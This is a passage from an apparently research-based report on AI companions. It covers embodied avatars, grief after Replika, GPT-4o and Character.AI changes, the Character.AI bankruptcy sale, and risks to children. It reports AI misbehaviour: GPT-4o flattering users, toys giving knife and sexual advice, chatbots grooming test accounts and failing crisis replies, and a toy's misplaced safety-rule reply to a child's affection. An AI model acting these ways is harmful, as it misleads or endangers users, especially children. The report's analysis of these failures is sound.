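These figures were mostly guides, tutors and sales assistants with limited conversation. The result suggests that a face has a modest effect on how people rate software, but it is weak evidence about whether they will miss a character after a year. An avatar might matter more in a long relationship, where the user sees the same face every evening, than in a single session with a tutor.

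In 2015, Jamy Li surveyed 33 experiments to find out whether a robot's physical presence affects how people respond to it. People tended to like robots more, and to find them more persuasive, when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. But people responded much the same to a video of a real robot as to an animated character on a screen. Li concluded that being in the room matters more than having a physical body.

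If that is right, Razer's figure on the desk and a life-sized figure in mixed reality glasses could affect people more than the same character on a phone. But Li's comparison does not settle this, because a mixed reality figure appears to be in the room but cannot be touched. Experiments with the Deskmate avatar would not settle it either, because the avatar stays on a screen.

### Imagining a companion in the room

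In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people what it would be like if their AI companion appeared beside them through mixed reality glasses. They recruited 12 men and 5 women from Reddit communities about AI companions. Fourteen were under 35, and ten had used a companion for more than a year. Twelve described theirs as a close friend and five as a romantic partner.

For three weeks, the participants kept a diary of everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or would have liked to. They described the form they wanted it to take and who should be able to see it, and many added photographs. The researchers then used generative AI to place companions in these photographs, in forms such as a life-sized figure or a flat character on the kitchen counter. One participant preferred to make her own images. Participants then looked at the pictures in interviews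 of about an hour and discussed how they would feel.

The participants therefore only imagined an embodied companion. A companion in a generated picture never lags, walks through a table or misunderstands a question, so people may have expected more comfort than a real product would give. The interviewers also asked participants to rank a list of risks and discuss how a body might intensify or change them. The answers help identify risks to test, but they cannot show how common or serious those risks would be.

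Almost everyone expected a body to make the companion more comforting. One man thought that seeing his companion occupy space would make him feel more accountable to it. Another said that a companion far away would feel like "a TV character rather than an actual companion", while others wanted it to keep a respectful distance.

*Intrusion* was the most immediate drawback. Participants expected a visible companion to block their view, distract them while they cooked or studied, and make driving dangerous. One woman was happy to text her companion from the bath but did not want its body near her there. She also feared that a companion that could walk around freely might come up behind her silently, so she wanted to hear its footsteps. Her fear is consistent with the experiments in which people back away from virtual figures.

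On *emotional dependence*, several participants expected a visible companion to seem more like a partner and less like a tool. One said switching to another AI might feel like cheating. Another argued that a voice without a body reminds users that they are not talking to a person, so they know they must eventually turn to people for help. A body might remove that reminder. Some worried that real partners would seem flawed or demanding by comparison. Others thought the companion could help people with social difficulties practise conversation, or make them more patient.

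Participants also expected to disclose more to a companion they could see, especially one that looked human. One man thought this was more dangerous than the emotional risk, because feelings may fade but leaked secrets can lead to blackmail years later. Participants also feared that if friends could see the companion and speak to it, it might repeat what they had told it in private. One was willing to let it say whether he was at home, but nothing more complicated. These risks would be in addition to those from what the glasses' own cameras and sensors record.

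A visible companion could also expose its user to social judgement. A figure at a restaurant table reveals the relationship even if nobody hears a word, while a text conversation is private unless someone reads the screen. One woman worried that people would assume she could not make friends, and one man thought strangers might work out that he was single. Participants wanted to decide who could see the companion, and 11 associated formal or sensitive places, such as an office, with keeping it visible only to themselves. They also expected it to dress and behave differently in public.

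The least familiar risk is what Chen and colleagues call *spatial authority*. A companion in mixed reality can point to a door or lead the way down a street, and several participants thought they would trust a visible guide more than a voice. One said that if the companion pointed him in the wrong direction, he might follow without question. He imagined it leading him away from an exit in an emergency, or towards a hot surface at home. Users have less time to question bad advice when they are following a figure than when they are reading text.

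Few participants rejected a body altogether, but many wanted the option to remove it. They preferred a voice alone for cooking, driving or studying, and one preferred the companion on a phone or wearable device in public. Some wanted a body that did not look human. One woman pictured a blue ball of flame that pulsed as it spoke, which she thought strangers would accept more readily than a human figure.

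Others liked that a companion without a body left more to the imagination. One man said that with a voice alone he could invent the companion's looks and personality, whereas a body would limit him to one form. Another complained that an avatar might have only a few gestures, such as waving or spinning, while with a voice "imagination is literally everything". He had used Ani, xAI's animated companion, so he may have been speaking partly from experience.

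### How much depends on the body

The robot experiment and companion users' expectations give some support to the idea that a body deepens the bond. The experiment is better evidence because it recorded what people disclosed rather than relying on predictions. But disclosure is not the same as attachment or dependence, and no result here shows that a body makes dependence more likely.

The idea that a body spoils what users imagine is based mainly on a few interviews, though it fits the finding that the realistic virtual therapist was the least popular of four. A simple or cartoonish body may avoid the problem by leaving more to the imagination. The AI streamer Neuro-sama has an animated avatar, which evidently hasn't spoiled the character for fans. An official face may also be more likely to disappoint someone who has spent two years picturing a companion than someone who sees the face from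 the start.

Other evidence suggests that conversation can matter more than form. Users of AI companions became attached to Study Bot, a plain text chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, giving the chatbot a voice made no detectable difference on average.

But the assigned topics made no detectable difference in that trial either, so it doesn't show that the content of a conversation matters more than its form. The trial's clearest association was with the amount of use. The mourning for AIBO robot dogs suggests that some people can form a bond without any conversation.

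Each of these ideas can be right about different people or different stages of a relationship. A body might attract someone to a companion or keep them in the room with it longer, while the quality of its replies might determine whether they keep returning for a year. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same character with and without a body for several months, and measure dependence separately from fondness. They would also need to let usage time vary and treat it as an outcome, or they would have the same problem as the ChatGPT trial.

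Until then, it is reasonable to expect that a bond will form mainly through conversation, with a modest and uncertain contribution from the body. The body matters more for risks that depend on location. A figure in mixed reality could startle a user from behind or lead them towards traffic, which a text companion cannot do, and this could happen on the first day, before the user had formed any bond with it.

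## What happens when a character is changed or withdrawn

A company can change an AI character's personality overnight, erase its memory or shut it down, and users may grieve even if the character never harmed them. Researchers have documented this grief after changes to Replika and ChatGPT, but they do not yet know how many users feel it or how long it lasts. Since October 2026, Character.AI users have faced the possible loss of their characters because of the company's bankruptcy.

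### A bond that one company can end

Unlike fear in a headset or emotional dependence, which arise from using a character, loss arises from what the provider does, so it can affect even people who use a companion lightly and have plenty of friends. The provider keeps the character's persona and memories on its own servers, along with the model that writes the replies. A new model may make the character curt. A new filter may block conversations that were possible the week before, and a fault may erase two years of shared history. A robot that relies on a server can stop talking when the server goes offline, even though nothing in the robot is broken.

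Media researchers have studied the nearest equivalent, which they call *parasocial break-up*. In 2004, Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would feel if their favourite television character went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do when a real relationship ends. Those with stronger bonds to the character expected more distress, and people with an anxious attachment style expected the most. Keren Eyal and Cohen later surveyed nearly 300 students just after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of the bond with a favourite character predicted distress better than anything else they measured, and lonelier students were more upset.

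A closer bond probably makes losing an AI companion harder too, but a television series ends more gently. Viewers of *Friends* knew the end date well in advance, watched the characters say goodbye and could return to old episodes. They also had millions of other viewers to talk to. A companion's user may have none of this. The character may even stay in service with the same name and face but behave differently.

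### Fourteen studies of grief

Research on the loss of AI companions is recent and sparse. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases and found 977 separate records, of which only 14 met their criteria. Users in these studies described distress at separation, low mood and isolation after updates, new content filters or server shutdowns, and some spoke of the change as a death.

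Two ideas from research on bereavement may explain why this grief can be hard to resolve. *Ambiguous loss* is a loss without a clear end, as when a relative goes missing or develops dementia. A companion that still answers but no longer seems like itself fits this description. *Disenfranchised grief* is grief that other people do not recognise. Someone whose chatbot has changed may tell nobody because they expect to be laughed at.

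To cope, some users avoided all chatbots afterwards, while others exported their old conversations, wrote down the character's traits and tried to rebuild it on another service.

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues rated 13 of the 14 studies as high in quality. Their checklist has no official cut-off, so they set their own, counting a study as high if it met at least four of five criteria. The criteria depend on the type of study, so an interview study can meet all five without being able to show how common an experience is. Seven of the 14 studies were purely qualitative, and none was a randomised trial. The search covered only articles that are free to read.

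The studies are good evidence that some users grieve, and they describe what that grief is like. They cannot show how common it is, because people who barely noticed a change have little reason to volunteer for an interview about it. They also cannot show that the loss caused a lasting decline in anyone's mental health. The review is suitably cautious in concluding that losing a companion "may be linked to" effects that resemble a break-up.

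### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

Researchers could not ethically take away companions that people love, but companies have done so, creating what researchers call natural experiments. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion had become cold or had turned into someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, from ChatGPT's menu. Both companies partly reversed these changes in response to protests. In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days of removing it.

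Hamada and Gu summarise the analysis of 54,861 posts, which covered both events and included seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total. De Freitas and colleagues examined the Replika change in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. After the update, users tended to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted how much they mourned and how much worse they thought the new version was than the original. In further experiments, users expected to mourn their companion more than they would mourn other products.

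The main strength of this evidence is its timing. Thousands of people lost the same thing in the same week, for reasons unrelated to their own mood, so a sudden rise in distress is unlikely to reflect loneliness they already felt.

Posts are a poor guide to how many people suffered, however, because the angriest users write the most. Both events also involved losses besides the character. Replika subscribers lost a feature they had paid for, and some ChatGPT users lost a tool they relied on for work. People can be furious about either without grieving. Surveys can help separate anger from grief by asking whether the character still seems the same, but they depend on users describing their own feelings accurately.

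### Robot dogs, Moxie and Ani

Sony stopped making its AIBO robot dogs in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Former Sony engineers kept some working with parts from others. Before a dog was taken apart for parts, its owner could say goodbye at a public memorial service in a temple, where the owner's grief was accepted as reasonable. The dogs did not need a server, so they broke down at different times, and owners had years to get used to the idea of losing them.

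Embodied, the Californian company that made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. The robots relied on a remote language model for conversation, so they were going to stop talking. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released OpenMoxie, software that lets technically skilled owners run the robot from a computer at home.

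xAI's Ani reportedly went offline for three days. Nobody seems to have studied how users reacted. Such an outage could show how people respond to separation alone, since the character comes back.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Colin Adams, the chief executive, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' fear of litigation. Families had sued over suicides and self-harm that they linked to the chatbots, and 46 states and territories were investigating. According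 to company filings cited in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), about 12 million people, including at least 2 million children, used the service each month, for an average of about two hours a day.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. If no suitable buyer came forward, it would wind the platform down, but it gave no date for this. The service still worked, and subscriptions and billing would continue. Users could export their data or delete their accounts, and the update linked to a page of support resources.

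A shutdown was a real possibility because the lawsuits and investigations had deterred buyers, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The offer did not include the app, so it would not have kept any characters running on its own. Disney also said it would hire most of the staff, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

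Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid for the platform. The judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction, and Character.AI announced the result on 2 December.

Reports give the winning bid as either $24.7 million in cash or more than $32 million in total. The higher figure comes from *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and includes "other valuable consideration", which must be worth more than $7 million. The announcement doesn't itemise this part, but it may resemble the non-cash part of the opening bid. According to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026), the buyer in that bid offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on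 some of the company's liabilities, including the cost of settling defaults on contracts it wanted to keep.

As of early December 2026, neither deal was final. The court was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### Who gets the conversations

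In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI and its users' data. The states wanted to guarantee data deletion and limit the commercial use of chats, according to Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026). The company's standard contract for bidders contained none of these conditions, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

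In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character.AI made statements about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), those statements expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. The contract also requires a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to block the sale, saying that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

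When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and that adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that Smirks and Pangs was committed to high privacy and safety standards, but whether anyone can enforce that commitment may depend on the court's order.

Protecting privacy can conflict with preventing grief, because a chat history contains a person's secrets as well as much of what makes a companion seem to know them. If the court required fresh consent from every user, someone who missed the email could lose a companion of three years. Without a consent requirement, intimate conversations would pass to a company that most users have never heard of. One compromise would be to lock each history until its owner decides, with a generous deadline. The current terms put privacy first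 for minors, although Character.AI had already barred them from open-ended chat.

Even if every account survives a sale, the characters may change under a new owner, with most of the staff at Disney.

### Grief as sadness and as harm

It is normal to feel sad after losing something you love. Like attachment, this sadness is not enough to show dependence, and it does not show whether the relationship was good or bad for the user.

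The case for calling grief a harm is stronger when the grief is severe, lasts for months or stops someone from working or sleeping. Some reactions to the Replika change worried other users enough that forum moderators posted suicide prevention resources. The American criteria for prolonged grief disorder require the death of a close person at least a year earlier, so the diagnosis cannot apply to the loss of a chatbot. Researchers could still measure the same symptoms, but they would need to begin before a change, which is difficult when companies give little warning, and follow people for a year.

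A company decides when to replace a model and how much notice to give, whereas nobody decides when a pet will die of old age. The company therefore bears some responsibility even for ordinary sadness if it could easily have softened it. Some changes have to be made quickly, however. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A company that restores a popular character to end an outcry may also restore the trait that made it risky.

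It is unclear whether a body makes the loss worse. People grieved for GPT-4o, which had no face, so grief doesn't require a body. A silent Moxie on a child's shelf is a daily reminder, whereas a deleted app leaves little behind. But a body can also help. AIBO's owners had something to take to a temple, and other people could see what they had lost. If an avatar keeps the same face after an update but replies differently, the loss could be more ambiguous.

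### What an orderly closure would include

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues suggest that the lack of clear procedures for ending a companion may add to users' disorientation. The table compares steps that an orderly closure could include with what Character.AI told its users in October.

| Step | Purpose | What Character.AI told users |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a fixed end date | Gives users time to prepare and say goodbye | The platform would close if no suitable bid came; no date |
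| Export of chats, persona and memories | Lets users keep a record or rebuild the character | Users could export their data |
| Control over what happens to chats | Prevents an unwanted transfer | Users could delete their accounts; the privacy policy still applied |
| No charges for a service about to end | Avoids adding a financial loss | Billing was unchanged; the company intended to give notice of changes to paid features |
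| Support for distressed users | Helps people whose grief others may dismiss | A link to support resources |
| A way to keep the character running | Avoids the loss altogether | The company hoped to find a buyer |

These steps are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence on how well they work, and some could backfire. A long countdown might prolong the distress, and a rebuilt character that is almost right might be more upsetting than none. A final conversation would need careful design, because a character that begged to stay would make leaving harder.

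For a robot or toy, the maker could deposit the software needed to keep it working with a third party when the product goes on sale, to be released if the company closes. Moxie's owners had to rely on the company to produce something similar after the money had run out. When a company replaces a character's model, it could keep the old version available for a time. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o after the protests, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

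An orderly closure costs money, which a failing company is unlikely to have. At the rate Character.AI was losing money, three more months of normal service would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the cash in the winning bid. Keeping the old chats readable and the export tool working would cost far less, and a company could set that money aside while it is still solvent.

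## Children and adolescents

The risks of AI characters change as children grow. A four-year-old may believe that a talking toy loves them, while a fifteen-year-old usually knows that a companion is software but can still become attached to it. In one experiment, young children obeyed a familiar character more readily when they saw it in a headset than on a television. Small studies have found that AI toys often misunderstand children, and testers have gotten some of them to give sexual and dangerous advice. The most serious allegations concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The best-known case was settled before a court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

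### How young children judge a character

Children judge separately whether a character is alive, whether it has feelings and whether it can be a friend. Preschoolers rely heavily on behaviour, so something that moves by itself and responds to them at the right moment seems to have a mind. In the early school years, children learn that living things eat, grow and die, so they can conclude that a robot is not alive, but they may still think it can be sad.

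In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 play with Robovie, a humanoid robot that hidden researchers controlled. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested. Most of the children later said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. About half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet, though far fewer thought it had a right to its freedom. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to treat it as a social and moral being.

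Younger children may also trust a character more. Bailey, Bailenson and colleagues, in *Virtual reality's effect on children's inhibitory control, social compliance, and sharing*, describe an experiment in which children made decisions using information from a live person and a virtual character on a television. Children aged 7 and 9 mostly relied on the person. The 5-year-olds used both sources equally and were much more likely to say the character could see them.

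Affection is harder to interpret, because children also hug dolls and pretend to feed them without believing that the dolls are hungry. In ordinary pretend play, though, the child makes up both sides of the conversation and can change the story at will, whereas an AI toy supplies its own side. When the toy tells a three-year-old that it is their friend, the child has few cues for deciding whether that is part of a game.

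### Grover in a headset and on television

Bailey and Bailenson's team tested whether a headset increases a character's influence on young children. They randomly assigned 52 children aged 4 to 6 to meet Grover, the blue puppet from *Sesame Street*, in a VR headset or on a 32-inch television. They chose a familiar character to avoid frightening the children. Grover greeted each child, asked them to come closer and led a two-and-a-half-minute game of Simon Says, in which players should copy an action only if they hear "Simon says" first. Afterwards, a researcher gave each child ten stickers and said Grover was collecting them too.

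| What the children did | Headset | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Walked towards Grover when he asked | 15 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Score for not moving without "Simon says" (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Gave Grover at least one sticker | 15 of 21 | 21 of 24 |
| Average stickers given, all children | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Average stickers given, among those who gave any | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The differences in walking and in the game were statistically significant. Children who wore the headset understood the rules as well as the others did, but found it harder to stop themselves from copying Grover. Impulse control develops quickly at this age, and a life-sized figure may be harder to ignore than a small one. This matters when a commercial character suggests one more game, because refusing also requires the child to resist an impulse.

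The result for walking is less clear than it seems because stepping forward brought Grover closer in the headset but did not change the picture on the television. Some children watching the television may therefore have seen no point in moving.

The sticker result is weaker still. Across all the children, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). It became significant only when the researchers excluded children who gave nothing, who were more common in the headset group. Excluding them undoes the random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in generosity from the start.

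Neither group became more distressed, and about nine in ten children in each group said the game was fun. But Grover was a friendly character with a fixed script, and the children met him for only a few minutes.

### False memories

In an earlier experiment at Bailenson's Stanford University laboratory, he and Kathryn Segovia tested whether VR could make children remember things that had never happened. They told 55 preschoolers and young schoolchildren about invented events, such as swimming with whales. Some children then imagined the event, some watched a virtual version of themselves doing it, some watched a virtual version of another child doing it, and the rest waited. The researchers questioned the children before this step, immediately after it and about five days later.

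The schoolchildren who had seen themselves in VR or had only imagined the event formed more false memories than those who had waited. The preschoolers were equally likely to form false memories in every group.

*Immersive Horizons* (Kaufman, Zosh and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on VR and children, cites such work when it warns that VR may make young children susceptible to false memories. In this experiment, however, the youngest children were susceptible in general, and VR did not measurably increase their susceptibility. Among the older children, VR did not clearly produce more false memories than imagination did. The groups were also tiny, with about seven children of each age range in each condition.

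Language models sometimes invent past events, and a child might come to remember an event that an AI character made up. For example, a character might warmly remind a child of a trip to the beach that never took place. The child's trust in the character could make a false memory more likely, and so could a headset that showed the trip.

### Learning from a trusted character

That trust can also help children learn. Sandra Calvert's group at Georgetown University has studied young children's parasocial relationships with characters, partly by asking whether a character is a friend, makes them feel safe and tells them things they believe. In earlier research, toddlers learned to order objects by size better from Elmo, whom they knew, than from an unfamiliar character. Other toddlers played for three months with a new character, either a puppet or an interactive toy. Those who looked after the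 toy most affectionately later learned the most from the character on a screen.

*Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* reports studies by Calvert, Putnam and colleagues in which 217 children, with an average age of almost five, played a maths game with the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. The game taught them that adding one to a number gives the next number. Dora seemed to understand what the children said, but a hidden researcher chose her replies.

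Children who felt closer to Dora, and those who talked to her more about the maths, answered faster and more accurately. This does not prove that the bond caused the learning, because confident or talkative children might both connect with Dora more easily and do better at maths. Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. Children did better on a later task with physical objects if they had seen Dora than if the game had no visible character. They also did better when Dora's replies depended on what they had said, apparently because they then talked more about maths.

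The benefit had limits. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, points out that children answered just as quickly during the game when they heard only a responsive voice. The study tested learning only straight after the game, so nobody knows how long it lasted. A person also chose Dora's words, and that person could understand a mumbled answer and would never have strayed from arithmetic. A child who believes Dora about sums might also believe a less reliable character about something dangerous, such as playing with matches.

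### What children make of AI toys

Researchers have begun to watch children play with toys that generate their own replies. University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* summarises a year-long project in which researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio, then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were aged 3 to 5, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*.

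Some of the children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, stressed that this might just reflect the children's vivid imaginations. But Gabbo was poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it a pretend present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

Gabbo's replies to children's feelings were worse. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo reminded the child to follow "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, described itself as a happy little bot and proposed to keep the fun going. The researchers worry that such a reply could lead a child to think their sadness is unimportant. They also worry that children who confide in a toy may not tell an adult, and so get no comfort from either.

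Older children were more sceptical. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, observed eight children aged 6 to 11 in two sessions with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and a rocket called Grok (not xAI's chatbot). The children began by asking the toy's name, birthday and favourite number, as they might with a new classmate. One girl hugged her toy when it named a lucky number. She was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to call.

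The children also tested what the toys' bodies could do. One boy tickled a toy's toes and wished it would laugh. Another thought it was "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". When he and a friend finally found a sum the toy couldn't do, the friend cheered.

The toys often failed in simpler ways. They stopped only at the exact words "go to sleep", so "go to bed" had no effect. They forgot requests, talked over the children and sent them to Curio's phone app, which two boys called advertising. The children repeated themselves, moved closer, shouted, shook the toys and banged them on the head. Two boys told their toy it was under arrest. Most children kept trying for a long time before they gave up, so a toy can hold a child's attention by working badly.

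In the largest of these studies, *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 pupils aged 7 to 9 designed AI versions of their own toys in a two-week school workshop. Each child uploaded a photograph of a toy and described its job, personality and rules, and a language model then played the character on a screen. Most children gave their toys kind personalities and helpful roles. The children tested the toys' knowledge, identity and memory. When a toy behaved unexpectedly, they usually corrected it or asked again, and few changed its settings.

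The preschoolers met Gabbo with a parent nearby, while the older children played in groups with researchers they already knew, who encouraged them to criticise. Because the settings differed, the results don't establish that children become immune to AI toys at about the age of six. An eight-year-old who mocks a toy in front of friends might still confide in it alone at bedtime.

### Toys that say unsuitable things

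*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes tests in which adults looked for serious failures in seven AI toys. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published the tests in November 2026. GoLabs' AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives at home and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the seller markets for children as young as three, gave advice on sexual bondage, as it had the year before. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

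The tests also show that a company can fix these problems. In 2025, FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma teddy bear after PIRG found that it would talk at length about sex. In 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, gave AI toys its worst rating, "Unacceptable", in *AI Toys* (2026). Its testers had talked to Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu and the robot Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They judged 27 per cent of the replies unsuitable for children, according to Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026). Those replies touched on topics including self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play.

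The rate of unsuitable replies in testing, one in four, may not apply to a child at home, because testers push towards dangerous subjects on purpose and few four-year-olds would think to ask about bondage. But a young child might well ask where the matches are, and could keep talking long enough for the filters to weaken. Curio told Michigan Public (2025) that it had designed its guardrails to protect children and that it encourages parents to monitor conversations.

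Stricter filters could also make toys worse at comforting children. Gabbo's reply to "I love you" sounds like a safety rule triggered at the wrong moment. A toy that refuses every difficult subject would pass a test for sexual content but could still leave a frightened child without an answer. Testers therefore need to check how a toy responds to ordinary sadness as well as what it says about dangerous objects such as knives.

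### What parents hope and fear

Parents often see benefits and risks in the same features. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour et al., 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. The parents thought that an AI that can play characters could help children who struggle to join in role-play, or help tired parents take part. They also feared that it would do the imagining for children, and that children would become attached to it or spend less time with people. They opposed using AI in play without understanding how it works and how it affects children over the long term.

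In the Cambridge project, most parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. Many also worried about children forming one-sided bonds with the toys and where the recordings would go. The researchers recommend that parents play alongside the child and keep the toy in a shared room. A parent can then notice when the toy ignores the child's sadness and respond to the child themselves.

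### How many teenagers use AI companions

Teenagers mostly meet AI characters on their phones. The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, which found that 52 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month (reported in Knox, Bradford and colleagues, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). The survey defined AI companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk to at any time, and that are designed for conversations that feel personal. It also counted general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them this way.

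This definition is broader than the one used here, which covers only characters meant for an ongoing relationship. Someone who asks ChatGPT once a fortnight how to apologise to a friend could count as a regular user. Only about a third of the teenagers said they had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation and role-play. Four in five users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 per cent spent less.

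In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, 64 per cent of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 9 per cent used Character.AI and about 12 per cent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Regular companionship is therefore probably much less common than the 52 per cent figure suggests, though even a few per cent of American teenagers would be hundreds of thousands of people.

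### Attachment and sexual role-play

Adolescents are becoming more independent of their parents and working out who they are, and bonding with a media figure can help with both. *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence* notes that adolescents pay more attention to celebrities than other age groups do, and that their one-sided bonds tend to be intense. An AI character also replies, and the conversation is private, so a shy 14-year-old can practise flirting with it without risking humiliation at school the next day.

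Direct evidence of dependence comes mainly from teenagers' own accounts. In research that Oh and colleagues cite, some teenagers who began using companion chatbots creatively or playfully became strongly attached to them and overused them. Matt Namvarpour and colleagues found this pattern in 318 Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Some users described losing sleep, neglecting schoolwork, and repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app. These posts show what dependence can look like at this age but not how common it is.

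Figures on romance need similar care. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 19 per cent of high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Because the question included people the students knew, dozens of students at one school could have been reporting the same relationship.

There is better evidence that companies made sexual conversations available to minors. In their review, Knox and colleagues cite a news report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after a reporter asked about it. Knox and colleagues also note that when xAI released a sexually explicit companion, Apple's App Store reportedly listed the Grok app as suitable from age 12.

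In September 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI's chatbots and adults using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, most commonly grooming and sexual exploitation. The testers were advocates looking for harm, so the rate is a poor guide to typical conversations, but the safeguards for minors often failed.

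Little is known about how sexual role-play with software affects adolescents. Curiosity about sex is normal at this age, and a fictional scene may be safer than a conversation with an adult stranger. But a character that never refuses could give adolescents a misleading idea of consent, and one that pursues a reluctant child teaches them to expect pressure. Researchers can't ethically assign minors to such conversations, so they will have to observe those who have already had them.

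### Self-harm

About one in five American high school students seriously considers suicide in a given year, so many suicidal teenagers would use AI companions even if the companions had no effect on suicide. A death after months of chatting therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. Whether a chatbot responds well to someone in danger is easier to test.

In 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as adolescents in crisis, including some with suicidal thoughts and some who had been sexually assaulted. General assistants responded appropriately about 83 per cent of the time and companion chatbots about 22 per cent. The companions' personas may explain part of this gap, since a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend has to break character to recommend a helpline. The conversations were short, and the models have changed since then.

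Chatbots may also help some young people. In another 2025 survey, about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and over nine in ten of those users found it at least somewhat helpful. This does not show that the advice helped them recover, but some of them may have had nobody else to ask.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

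Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months and talked intensively to a chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders.

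Garcia alleged that the company had knowingly offered a dangerous product to children. According to her complaint, the chatbots had sexual conversations with her son, one presented itself as a therapist, and he withdrew from his family and sport as his use grew. She also alleged that the character asked about his suicidal thoughts and failed to direct him to help. In the last messages quoted in the complaint, he spoke of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so.

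The existence of the messages is better established than their effect. In other exchanges, which *The New York Times* published, the character told him not to hurt himself. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder during the months he was using the app. His use could have caused these difficulties, they could have drawn him to the app, or both.

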